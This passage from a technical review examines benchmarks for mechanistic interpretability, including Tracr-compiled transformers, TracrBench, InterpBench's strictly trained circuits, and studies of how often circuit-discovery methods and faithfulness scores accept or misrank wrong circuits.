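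They applied the tests to the two compiled circuits from Conmy and colleagues' study and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Two of those four were in GPT-2 small. They were the IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two were in smaller models. They were an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

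| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful. According to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring edges differed significantly from the useless ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without losing faithfulness.

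Shi and colleagues take the compiled circuits' success as support for the tests. This success suggests that the tests accept true circuits, though the sample is only two, and a test that accepted everything would have done equally well. Shi and colleagues don't report running the tests on false circuits, such as the compiled ones with an edge missing or replaced, so their results don't show how often the tests accept false circuits.

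The design of the strict tests makes this gap more serious. In all three, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. The 5% significance level therefore limits how often the tests reject good circuits. Accepting a bad circuit is a Type II error, which Shi and colleagues say they did not study for the equivalence and independence tests. The rate of these errors can be high when there is little data. For example, if a circuit beats the full model on only 30% of inputs, well outside the allowed range, the equivalence test would still pass it about 89% of the time with 20 test inputs and about 10% of the time with 200. The minimality test also uses a stricter significance level the more edges it checks, which protects good circuits but makes it easier for bad ones to pass.

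The compiled circuits' passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues couldn't run the equivalence test on these circuits, because a circuit that reproduces the model exactly never does better or worse than it. They reasonably counted this as a pass. For these models, the independence test uses the distance between the model's output and the correct answer as its score. A compiled model is right on every input, apart from tiny approximation errors, so its score is practically constant. If the score is exactly constant, it is independent of everything, and the test cannot reject any circuit in that model, right or wrong.

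A circuit passes Shi and colleagues' two more flexible tests only if there is good evidence in its favor. The sufficiency test requires evidence that the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the other two trained circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. The partial necessity test requires evidence that knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. In these tests, the 5% significance level does limit false confirmations, but only of the claim that a circuit beats most random ones. A circuit that is slightly wrong could also do that.

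### TracrBench

Two compiled models are too few to estimate any error rate well, and RASP programs are awkward to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have a language model write them. They chose 121 simple tasks on sequences, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. They gave a version of GPT-4 a description of each task, an explanation of RASP and some example programs.

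Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same answers as a handwritten Python function on 1,000 inputs.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that Tracr can't translate faithfully.
4. Tracr can compile it into weights.
5. The resulting transformer gives the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer also checked the 121 programs by hand and found only 49 correct, so they wrote the other 72 themselves. They later set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested newer models on the remaining 101. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 of them, mostly the easy ones, with up to five attempts at each. It could write 96% of the same programs in Python, however. These models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

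Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Researchers can use the dataset's 121 known mechanisms to make false hypotheses. Thurnherr and Scheurer didn't test any interpretability methods on it, so it has not yet produced an error rate.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Most weights in a compiled model are zero. Thurnherr and Scheurer consider the models unsuitable for developing new methods for this reason, and because their weight matrices have an unusual rank. They still think that any method that works on trained transformers should work on compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on something that only trained models have. They regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. (How much sparsity limits what such results say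 about ordinary models is a question for later.)

Apart from layers that do nothing, compiled models also contain only the components their program needs, whereas a trained model may have backup heads, components that work against the task, and other circuits running at the same time. A discovery method therefore has far fewer plausible wrong answers it could return for a compiled model, which may be why so many methods get perfect scores.

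Tracr keeps a separate direction for each variable through the whole network, even in layers that don't use it. This makes the model easy to read, but it also allows the error that Makelov and colleagues described. In `frac_prevs`, the dimension that marks the token "x" in the original input is disconnected after the first MLP, meaning that it still varies with the input but nothing later uses it. The `frac_prevs` dimension is still 0 at that point, but it is dormant because changing it would change the output.

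For the input "x a", the output at the second token is 1/2. Replacing `is_x` at that token with its value from "x x" changes the output to 1, as it should. Patching instead along the diagonal between the disconnected and the dormant dimension adds 1/2 to both. The head then adds its usual 1/2 to the `frac_prevs` dimension, and the output is again 1. The two patches agree for every pair of two-token inputs, so an interchange intervention test on these inputs would confirm, with 100% accuracy, the claim that the diagonal carries the "x" mark to the output, which is false according to the program. The objection that the network's dimensions may not be its real parts is weaker here than in the three-unit network, because the compiler assigned each variable its dimensions.

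Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix $W$ to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. Every layer reads from and writes to the smaller stream through $W$. The training loss penalized differences between the compressed and original models in both the final output and the output of each layer.

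The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, it dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't require it to tell apart. The important variables mostly kept their own directions, while the directions for positions overlapped. Researchers call this overlap superposition and think it is common in trained models.

The second model sorted a list of distinct numbers by working out each number's place in the sorted list and then moving it there. After compression it was still almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled model stores each target place by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. The program no longer described exactly how the model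 reached its answers, and Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels can't serve as exact ground truth after compression. Gupta and colleagues later took a different approach to getting realistic weights, which was to train a transformer to implement a chosen circuit and check that it did.

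## InterpBench: transformers trained to contain a known circuit

Ordinary training optimizes a network for correct answers but doesn't specify the mechanism that produces them. Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues proposed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, also trains the network to respond as a chosen algorithm would when internal values are swapped. Gupta and colleagues found that IIT leaves part of the network unchecked, so they developed a stricter version that checks that part too. They used it to train InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits and more natural weights than Tracr's.

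### Interchange intervention training and its gap

Before training, one assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. In every training step, one picks a variable $V$, a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, gives $V$ its source value in the algorithm, and makes the matching swap in the network. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(A, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

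The symbols are the same as in the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and $\mathrm{Loss}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

IIT only swaps parts of the network that have a variable assigned to them, so it cannot detect when a node outside the circuit affects the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the algorithm $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the circuit node computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds up all three. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the normal output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping the circuit node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is the algorithm's answer for 4, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping the node that computes $x$, which IIT never does, gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

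The circuit node can also compute only part of what it should. If it computes only $3x$ and each of the other nodes adds a constant 1, the model still gives the right answer after every swap of the circuit node.

Geiger and colleagues argued that a network with zero IIT loss has the algorithm as a "constructive abstraction", a formal notion from earlier work on causality. Gupta and colleagues reply on their project page that this notion covers interventions on every part of the network. Zero IIT loss establishes only that the network and algorithm agree when one swaps the assigned parts. When Gupta and colleagues trained transformers with IIT alone on 16 tasks, several components outside the circuit had large effects on the output.

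### The strict version

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) combines three losses:

- The IIT loss, as above, makes the components in the circuit carry the variables assigned to them.
- The strictness loss swaps a component outside the circuit and penalises the network if its output differs from the correct answer for the base input. This stops outside components from passing on information that changes the answer.
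- The behaviour loss compares the network's output with the correct answer when nobody intervenes. This keeps the network good at the task itself.

In the example, the strictness loss would penalise the nodes that compute $x$ and $-x$. It would not penalise the two nodes that each add a constant 1, because a constant has the same value on every input, so swapping it has no effect. Gupta and colleagues point out this limit.

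Gupta and colleagues also tried blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there. They report on their project page that neither worked as well as the strictness loss, perhaps because the untrained components kept adding noise to a very small residual stream. The strictness loss made some of these components' outputs much smaller.

### The models

InterpBench contains 86 models. For 85 of them, the algorithm comes from a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The last model implements the simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

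The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas compiled ones usually have one or two, and the extra heads don't belong to the circuit. Each head of the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. In the IOI model, however, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated the IOI model and 16 of the program-based models. The tasks are small, such as flagging spam by keywords, removing consecutive duplicates or computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". They trained the 16 models until IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on held-out inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

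The 69 models they added later often fall just short of 100%. Strict training doesn't always succeed. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more TracrBench cases in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and kept only the 8 that passed their "reconstruction check".

### Whether the planted circuit is the true one

Researchers can read a Tracr model's mechanism directly from its weights. For an InterpBench model, the main evidence for the circuit is that the network passes interchange interventions, the kind of test the benchmark is supposed to help evaluate. The claim that the network uses this circuit therefore needs support from other checks.

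Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changes when they intervene on a single component. Under resampling, the intervention used in training, no component outside the circuit changed more than 9% of outputs in any of the 16 models, and most changed none. Components inside the circuit usually changed all of them. In the IOI model, components inside the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of outputs, and those outside changed at most 0.1%. The difference was much smaller for the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where intervening on a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for other components. Some components outside that circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages leave out the first MLP, which isn't part of the published circuit but changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

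Mean ablation, which the training did not use, gave nearly the same results as resampling for the trained models. Zero ablation gave different results, showing that components outside the circuit had some effect in 8 of the 16 models. In the spam task, zeroing the circuit's own components changed no outputs, while zeroing a component outside the circuit changed up to 10% of outputs.

The first three numeric columns below give the largest effect of any single component outside the circuit, measured as the share of outputs changed. The last column gives the model's accuracy when mean ablation is applied to everything outside the circuit at once.

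| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all outside components ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Share of open minus closed tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Copy the input | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63% |
| Spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 89% |
| Emoji sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Constant contributions probably explain most of the zero-ablation results. A component that always outputs roughly the same vector acts like a fixed bias, which zero ablation removes but resampling and mean ablation leave in place. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit with large zero-ablation effects have outputs that vary little, though they could not explain all of them. It was similarly unclear whether the position information in Tracr's "x" model, also a fixed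 contribution, belongs to the circuit.

The last column shows a more troubling result. A faithfulness test that required 90% accuracy would reject the planted circuit in 9 of the 16 models. In those models, the outputs of the components outside the circuit must vary with the input, because replacing a constant output with its average would change nothing. Ablating these components together affects the answer, even though each looks harmless when ablated alone.

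Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that ablating many components at once gives the rest of the network values it never normally receives, which also happens in ordinary models. The other applies only to the two tasks with numerical answers, where they count an output as changed if it moves by 0.05. For the fraction of "x", accuracy rises from 0% to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, and to 99% with a tolerance of 0.5. This explanation is weak because the correct answer always lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would score 100% with a tolerance of 0.5.

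A third explanation is that the strictness loss for these 16 models swapped only one outside component at a time. Two components could then back each other up, so that only swapping both has an effect. For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the training to prevent this. Each training step selects each outside component with probability one half and swaps all the selected ones together. Checking every combination is infeasible for large networks, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional component. On their project page, Gupta and colleagues give this growth as one reason the approach doesn't scale, and they end by calling the work "completely useless".

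In the 16 InterpBench models, swapping a single component's activation between two inputs changes the answer almost only when the component is part of the planted circuit. A hypothesis is therefore false in a clear sense if it says that a head outside the planted circuit carries the relevant variable. It's less clear that a hypothesis is false if it adds an outside head that supplies a constant or helps only in combination with others. The benchmark also can't expose false claims about how a head works internally, because the training doesn't constrain this. For example, it doesn't determine whether the variable affects where the head attends or what it copies.

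### Attribution patching and subnetwork probing

ACDC, the edge-deleting algorithm from the Tracr experiments, needs a separate run of the model for every edge it considers. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges from a few runs. Mueller and colleagues write the estimate for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(a_u - a_u') \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

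Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and the altered input, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the model's score on the task. The first factor is how much $u$'s output changes, and the gradient is how strongly the score responds to a small change in $v$'s input.

This works badly when the effect of a small change doesn't predict the effect of a large one. In Conmy and colleagues' OR example, where both heads output 1 and the MLP computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, lowering one head's output slightly leaves the result at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and EAP scores both edges zero.

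EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the altered and the normal input. If both heads in the OR example move from 0 to 1 together, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. Each edge therefore scores 0.5, and the method finds both heads, while ACDC found only one. One version of EAP-IG moves the input embeddings and computes everything else from them. Another moves the activations one layer at a time, which takes longer.

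Subnetwork probing instead trains a mask, which has a number for each component that determines whether the component is kept or ablated. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty encourages removing as many components as possible. An edge version uses one number per edge.

### Which methods rank the true edges highest

Gupta and colleagues ran all of these on the 16 models and computed the AUROC for edges. They compared ACDC with each of the other methods:

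| ACDC compared with | Probability that ACDC's score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |

The probability is for a randomly chosen score from each method, so 0.5 means no difference. The paper reports a value of 0.541 as significant and names an unpaired test, but such a test on 16 models would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. The published values fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model and can detect small but consistent differences.

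ACDC clearly beats node subnetwork probing, a result that earlier tests on a few circuits could not show. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Node subnetwork probing doesn't select edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected if the method kept the components at both ends. If a true circuit runs from A to B to C, this rule adds a wrong edge from A to C even when the method picks exactly the right components. The edge version of subnetwork probing, which doesn't have this problem, comes much closer to ACDC.

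The data don't show whether ACDC or EAP-IG is better. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 on 16 models isn't enough evidence for that. On a task that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC. ACDC also tended to score lower on the trained models than on the compiled versions of the same tasks, so InterpBench seems to be the harder test.

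Plain EAP did worst. Gupta and colleagues inspected the trained models and found very small gradients, possibly because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%. They suggest that small gradients hurt EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, but not ACDC. Small gradients alone can't fully explain EAP's result, because dividing all its scores by a thousand would leave the ranking of edges, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. They would also have to distort the ranking, as in the OR example, where the score is flat around the normal input. That would also fit EAP-IG's good results, because EAP-IG measures gradients away from that flat region.

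The benchmark MIB gives a somewhat different ranking. Mueller and colleagues did not reuse the 16 models. They trained a new transformer on the simplified IOI circuit with the three strict losses, which took 70 hours on one GPU, and report these AUROC scores under the heading "InterpBench":

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, three types of ablation | 0.73–0.78 |
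| Uniform gradient sampling (trains a mask over edges) | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG, moving inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Here plain EAP does about as well as EAP-IG, so plain EAP's weakness on the 16 models may depend on the task or the training run. The comparison uses only one model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

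Exact patching ranked true edges below false ones more often than not, which is strange because EAP is an approximation to it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time misses how they work together. Neither reason is fully convincing, since too few examples would normally pull a score towards 0.5 rather than far below it, and EAP also treats edges separately. On the same task in GPT-2 small, exact patching was the best method by a faithfulness-based measure, so a researcher who had only that model would have ranked it first.

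Two more recent methods score higher, though Tan and colleagues describe them only as competitive with the older ones. For the first, they trained a neural network on models with known circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuit of a new model. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 held-out cases, which included one of their own models. The second, which fits a separate predictor to each model without seeing any true circuits, reached 0.950. The first method also has an advantage that might not carry over to ordinary models. Strict training can shrink the outputs of components outside the circuit, and a predictor trained on such models could learn to treat small outputs as a sign that a component is outside the circuit.

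### Counts of wrong edges

The error counts given earlier for EAP-IG come from a June 2026 comparison by Yin and colleagues, which also covered EAP and their own method, CircuitLasso, on the same 16 models. CircuitLasso uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It treats the remaining weights as edges and makes no interventions.

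| Method | Spurious edges per case | Missed edges per case | Missed edges as share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% |

The errors are spread unevenly across tasks, which the averages don't show. All of CircuitLasso's spurious edges and most of EAP-IG's come from two tasks: labelling the trend in a list of numbers and extracting the unique tokens from a string. On the trend task, each of the three methods returned two wrong edges and none of the three real ones.

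A low count of spurious edges can also mean that a method returned few edges. CircuitLasso returned no edges in three tasks, which counts as zero spurious edges. Yin and colleagues consider spurious edges the worse kind of mistake in practice. That may be right for someone who wants a few reliable connections, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a proposed mechanism is correct.

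Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. In each of these, EAP-IG found exactly one of the two edges and added no wrong ones. The two edges presumably lead from the input to one component and from that component to the output. If so, one edge alone can't carry anything from input to output, and a faithfulness test would probably reject the circuit EAP-IG found.

These counts describe what a search returns before anyone has tested it, so none of them is a false confirmation rate. Dividing the number of spurious edges by the number of edges outside the circuit would give a false positive rate for edges, but not the share of false circuits that pass a test. None of the three methods returned exactly the planted circuit on any of the 16 models, so one could run a faithfulness test with a fixed threshold on all of these wrong circuits and count how many pass. Yin and colleagues only compared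 the circuits' edges with the true ones. The threshold would also have to let the planted circuits pass, and 90% accuracy under mean ablation would not.

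## Choosing between equal-sized circuits by faithfulness score

Researchers searching for a circuit often find several candidates and keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. This requires no acceptance threshold, but it works only if the better circuit scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Chuqin Geng, Li Zhang and colleagues measured how often this condition fails.

### Misranking

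They score a circuit by how closely its output probabilities match the full model's on a set of validation prompts:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the circuit, $a$ is the type of ablation applied outside it, and $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible answer. A perfect match scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

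To decide which of two circuits is really better, they use a second measure on different prompts. Held-out agreement is the share of answers on which the circuit and the full model agree. For tasks with one answer per prompt,

$$Q(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{S,\text{resample}}(x) = \hat{y}_M(x)\}\big]$$

The circuit has to match the model's answer even when the model is wrong. (The greater-than task is an exception, where any later year counts.) $Q$ always uses resampling, whatever ablation the score uses. Misranking means that circuit $B$ has higher agreement than circuit $W$, but $W$ has the higher score:

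$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

Both circuits in a pair have the same size, since a larger circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model. Geng and colleagues used 100 validation prompts and 100 held-out prompts per task. For resampling, they took replacement values from three other prompts in turn.

### Rivals made by swapping parts

They began without any search method. They took the planted circuits of ten InterpBench models and four published circuits in ordinary models: the IOI, greater-than and acronym circuits in GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit in a four-layer transformer. From each circuit they removed some parts and added the same number from outside it. They swapped either a single part or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, with 30 versions at each level. Most tasks therefore had 180 rivals, which form 16,110 pairs. These are the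 shares of rival pairs that the score misranked:

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks (lowest to highest) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Tossing a coin would misrank at most half of the pairs on average. With zero ablation, the faithfulness score misranked a larger share on the greater-than task and on two InterpBench tasks.

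Most misrankings under resampling involve small differences in agreement. In the ordinary models, half involve a difference of one percentage point or less, which for most of these tasks is at most three answers out of 300. Another sample of prompts could easily reverse these rankings. Only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs, or 0.7% of all pairs, differ by five points or more. Under zero ablation, such large differences occur in 21% of all pairs.

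The comparisons with planted circuits come closest to measuring a false confirmation rate. A test that accepts any circuit scoring above the planted one is about as strict as a threshold can be without rejecting the planted circuit itself. For the InterpBench tasks, Geng and colleagues made 570 rival circuits that lacked at least half of the planted circuit's edges. By their counts, this test would accept none of the rivals under resampling or mean ablation, but 180 (32%) under zero ablation. On one task, all 30 rivals with three quarters of their edges swapped scored above the planted circuit under zero ablation. These 30 agreed with the model on an average of 11% of held-out answers, while the planted circuit agreed on 99.9%.

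A likely reason is that KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Zero ablation removes constant contributions from outside the circuit, which several InterpBench models rely on. If the planted circuit gives a confident wrong answer without them, it scores far below a rival that spreads its probability over many answers. In a quarter of the misranked comparisons with planted circuits under zero ablation, the two scores differ by more than 48. A gap that large can occur only if one of the circuits gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the model.

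The four published circuits show a similar pattern. With its threshold set at the true circuit's score, the test would accept none of 240 heavily edited rivals under resampling, one under mean ablation and 49 under zero ablation. Of those 49, 46 are on the greater-than task. In an ordinary model, however, nobody can set the threshold this way, and a looser one would accept more rivals.

Heavily edited rival circuits resemble random circuits, and comparison with random circuits is a weak check for the reasons given earlier. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, each of the 75 circuits ranked above all 100 random edge sets of the same size.

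### Circuits that search methods return

Geng and colleagues then ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing 30 times each on all fourteen tasks, and trimmed every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. They compared only distinct circuits found by the same method. Under resampling on the ordinary models, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs from edge subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for edge subnetwork probing.

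The rates are higher for the ordinary models than for swapped parts, probably because repeated runs of one method return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. Of the 959 misranked pairs in these models under resampling, only 36 differ by five points or more. Those 36 are 0.7% of all pairs, the same share as for the swapped circuits.

The first two rows below give the published rates for all methods together. The last two exclude pairs with equal agreement, based on the tie counts in the paper's appendix.

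| Pairs | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, all pairs | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| InterpBench, all pairs | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Ordinary models, without ties | 21.3% | 32.6% | 48.8% |
| InterpBench, without ties | 14.0% | 19.3% | 46.5% |

Pairs with equal agreement cannot count as misranked, and these ties make up 38% of the InterpBench pairs but only 15% of the others. Many InterpBench circuits, especially those from EAP-IG, reproduce every answer of the full model. Without the ties, the gap between the two groups shrinks, and under zero ablation it almost disappears. Choosing by the zero-ablation score is then little better than chance in both groups.

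The gap also depends on which score is used. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the logit difference and the probability difference, which measure how strongly a circuit favours the correct answer over the alternatives. With the logit difference under resampling, the rate is higher for InterpBench (21.7%) than for the ordinary models (16.4%). They caution that the two groups differ in their tasks and candidates as well as in how the models were made.

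Using several scores together can still miss mistakes, because the three scores are not independent checks. They all come from the same runs of the same ablated circuit. Among the circuits from search methods, the worse circuit scored higher on all three in 8.5% of comparisons on the ordinary models and 6.7% on InterpBench, counting each pair once for each type of ablation. Most of these differences were small, with only 144 comparisons on the ordinary models and 150 on InterpBench reaching five points. Among the swapped circuits, 2,378 of the 5,809 shared mistakes on the ordinary models and 6,851 of the 14,864 on InterpBench reached five points.

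### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the outputs of components outside a circuit, which changes the input to the components inside it. A circuit may therefore score well because it works well with the replacement values, even if another circuit of the same size better reproduces the model's normal behaviour.

Resampling can cause this too, even though every replacement value comes from a real prompt. Grant and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, combining parts of natural activations must eventually give an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations for some class lie within distance 1 of the origin. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both meet this condition, but taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second point gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from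 the origin.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, had already drawn a similar distinction. Ablating a component can delete information the model needs, but it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two, they replaced each component's activation with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, this constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. They attribute the extra damage from those three methods to spoofing. If they are right, standard ablations mostly measure the effect of the replacement, not how much the model needs the component.

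To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in agreement, and the one with lower agreement scored higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. Half of the pairs came from InterpBench. Of the 100 pairs, 50 involved resampling, 25 mean ablation and 25 zero ablation. They covered all 51 combinations of task and method that had a suitable pair. The average difference in agreement was 3.36 points, so these cases are clearer than most misrankings.

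Geng and colleagues grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them, then chose some of these groups at random and restored the values that their connections carry in the full model. They treated both circuits the same way and left the circuits' edges unchanged. They tried restoring about 80% of the groups, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten random choices at each level. They counted a case as reversed if at least one choice gave the better circuit the higher score on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

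This worked in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, a choice at the 5% level was enough. That typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component, through about 17 connections.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the values coming from outside the circuit. The evidence that restoring the model's own values corrects the ranking is weaker, because each case had up to 50 chances to reverse. The ten attempts at the 80% level reversed 92 cases, but ten independent random changes would do as well if each had a 22% chance of reversing the order. Checking on new prompts rules out luck with the prompts, but almost any change of context might still reorder two similar circuits. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. An informative control would apply the same search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If it reversed most of those too, restoration would be changing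 the order regardless of which circuit was correct. As they acknowledge, the restored values can also supply information that a circuit could not compute alone.

There is separate evidence that an unnatural internal state can produce the right output through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt. They then trained distributed alignment search on these models, using a task that requires choosing between "he" and "she". When the extra pathways showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of the method's successes depended mostly on those pathways.

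The results were more reassuring in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, which had no planted pathways. In these models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal range, although this check can miss unusual combinations of normal values. Liu and Chen also changed the model at only one place per intervention. A faithfulness test replaces the values on every edge outside the circuit, so their low figure may not apply to such tests.

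### Problems with held-out agreement

All these misranking rates assume that the circuit with higher held-out agreement is the better one. Because agreement uses resampling, the resampling score has an advantage over the other two. Miller and colleagues note that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. In their view, zero ablation suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits those who take that behavior for granted. A zero-ablation score that disagrees with $Q$ may therefore sometimes be a reasonable measure of faithfulness on a different task.

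The score and the agreement can also conflict on a single prompt with the same ablation. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit picks the wrong name but has a KL divergence of 0.007, while the second picks the right name with a divergence of 0.69. Ranking the first circuit higher is a mistake by the definition above, even though it reproduces the model's nearly even split much better.

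The planted circuits themselves do not always win on agreement. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agree with the full model more often on average than the planted circuit does, and on the tenth both reach 100%. This affects the counts. Under zero ablation, 132 of 295 comparisons between a planted circuit and an EAP-IG circuit count as misranked. In at least 85 of these, the EAP-IG circuit had the higher agreement and the score put the planted circuit first. A researcher looking for the planted mechanism would not call that an error. (The earlier calculation with heavily edited rivals mostly avoids this problem, because on nine of the ten tasks those rivals agreed with the model on only 3–21% of answers on average.)

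On the remaining task, even rival circuits with three quarters of their edges swapped matched 90% of the model's answers, so high agreement there is very weak evidence about the mechanism. On the docstring task, by contrast, the published circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers under resampling, and circuits from the best search method averaged 37%. Any reasonable threshold would reject all of these circuits, so a misranking there means choosing the wrong one of two circuits that both fail.

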